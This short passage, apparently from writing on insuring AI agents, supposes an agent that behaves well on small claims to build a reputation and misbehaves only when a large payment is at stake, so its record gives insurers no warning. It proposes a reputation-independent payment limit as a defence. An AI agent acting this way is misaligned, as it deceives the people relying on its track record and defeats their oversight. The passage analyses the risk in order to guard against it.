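An agent could also build a reputation on small claims and misbehave only when a large payment is at stake. Its recent results would all be good, so the insurer would have no warning from them. The insurer can reduce the possible loss by setting a payment limit that does not rise with the agent's reputation.
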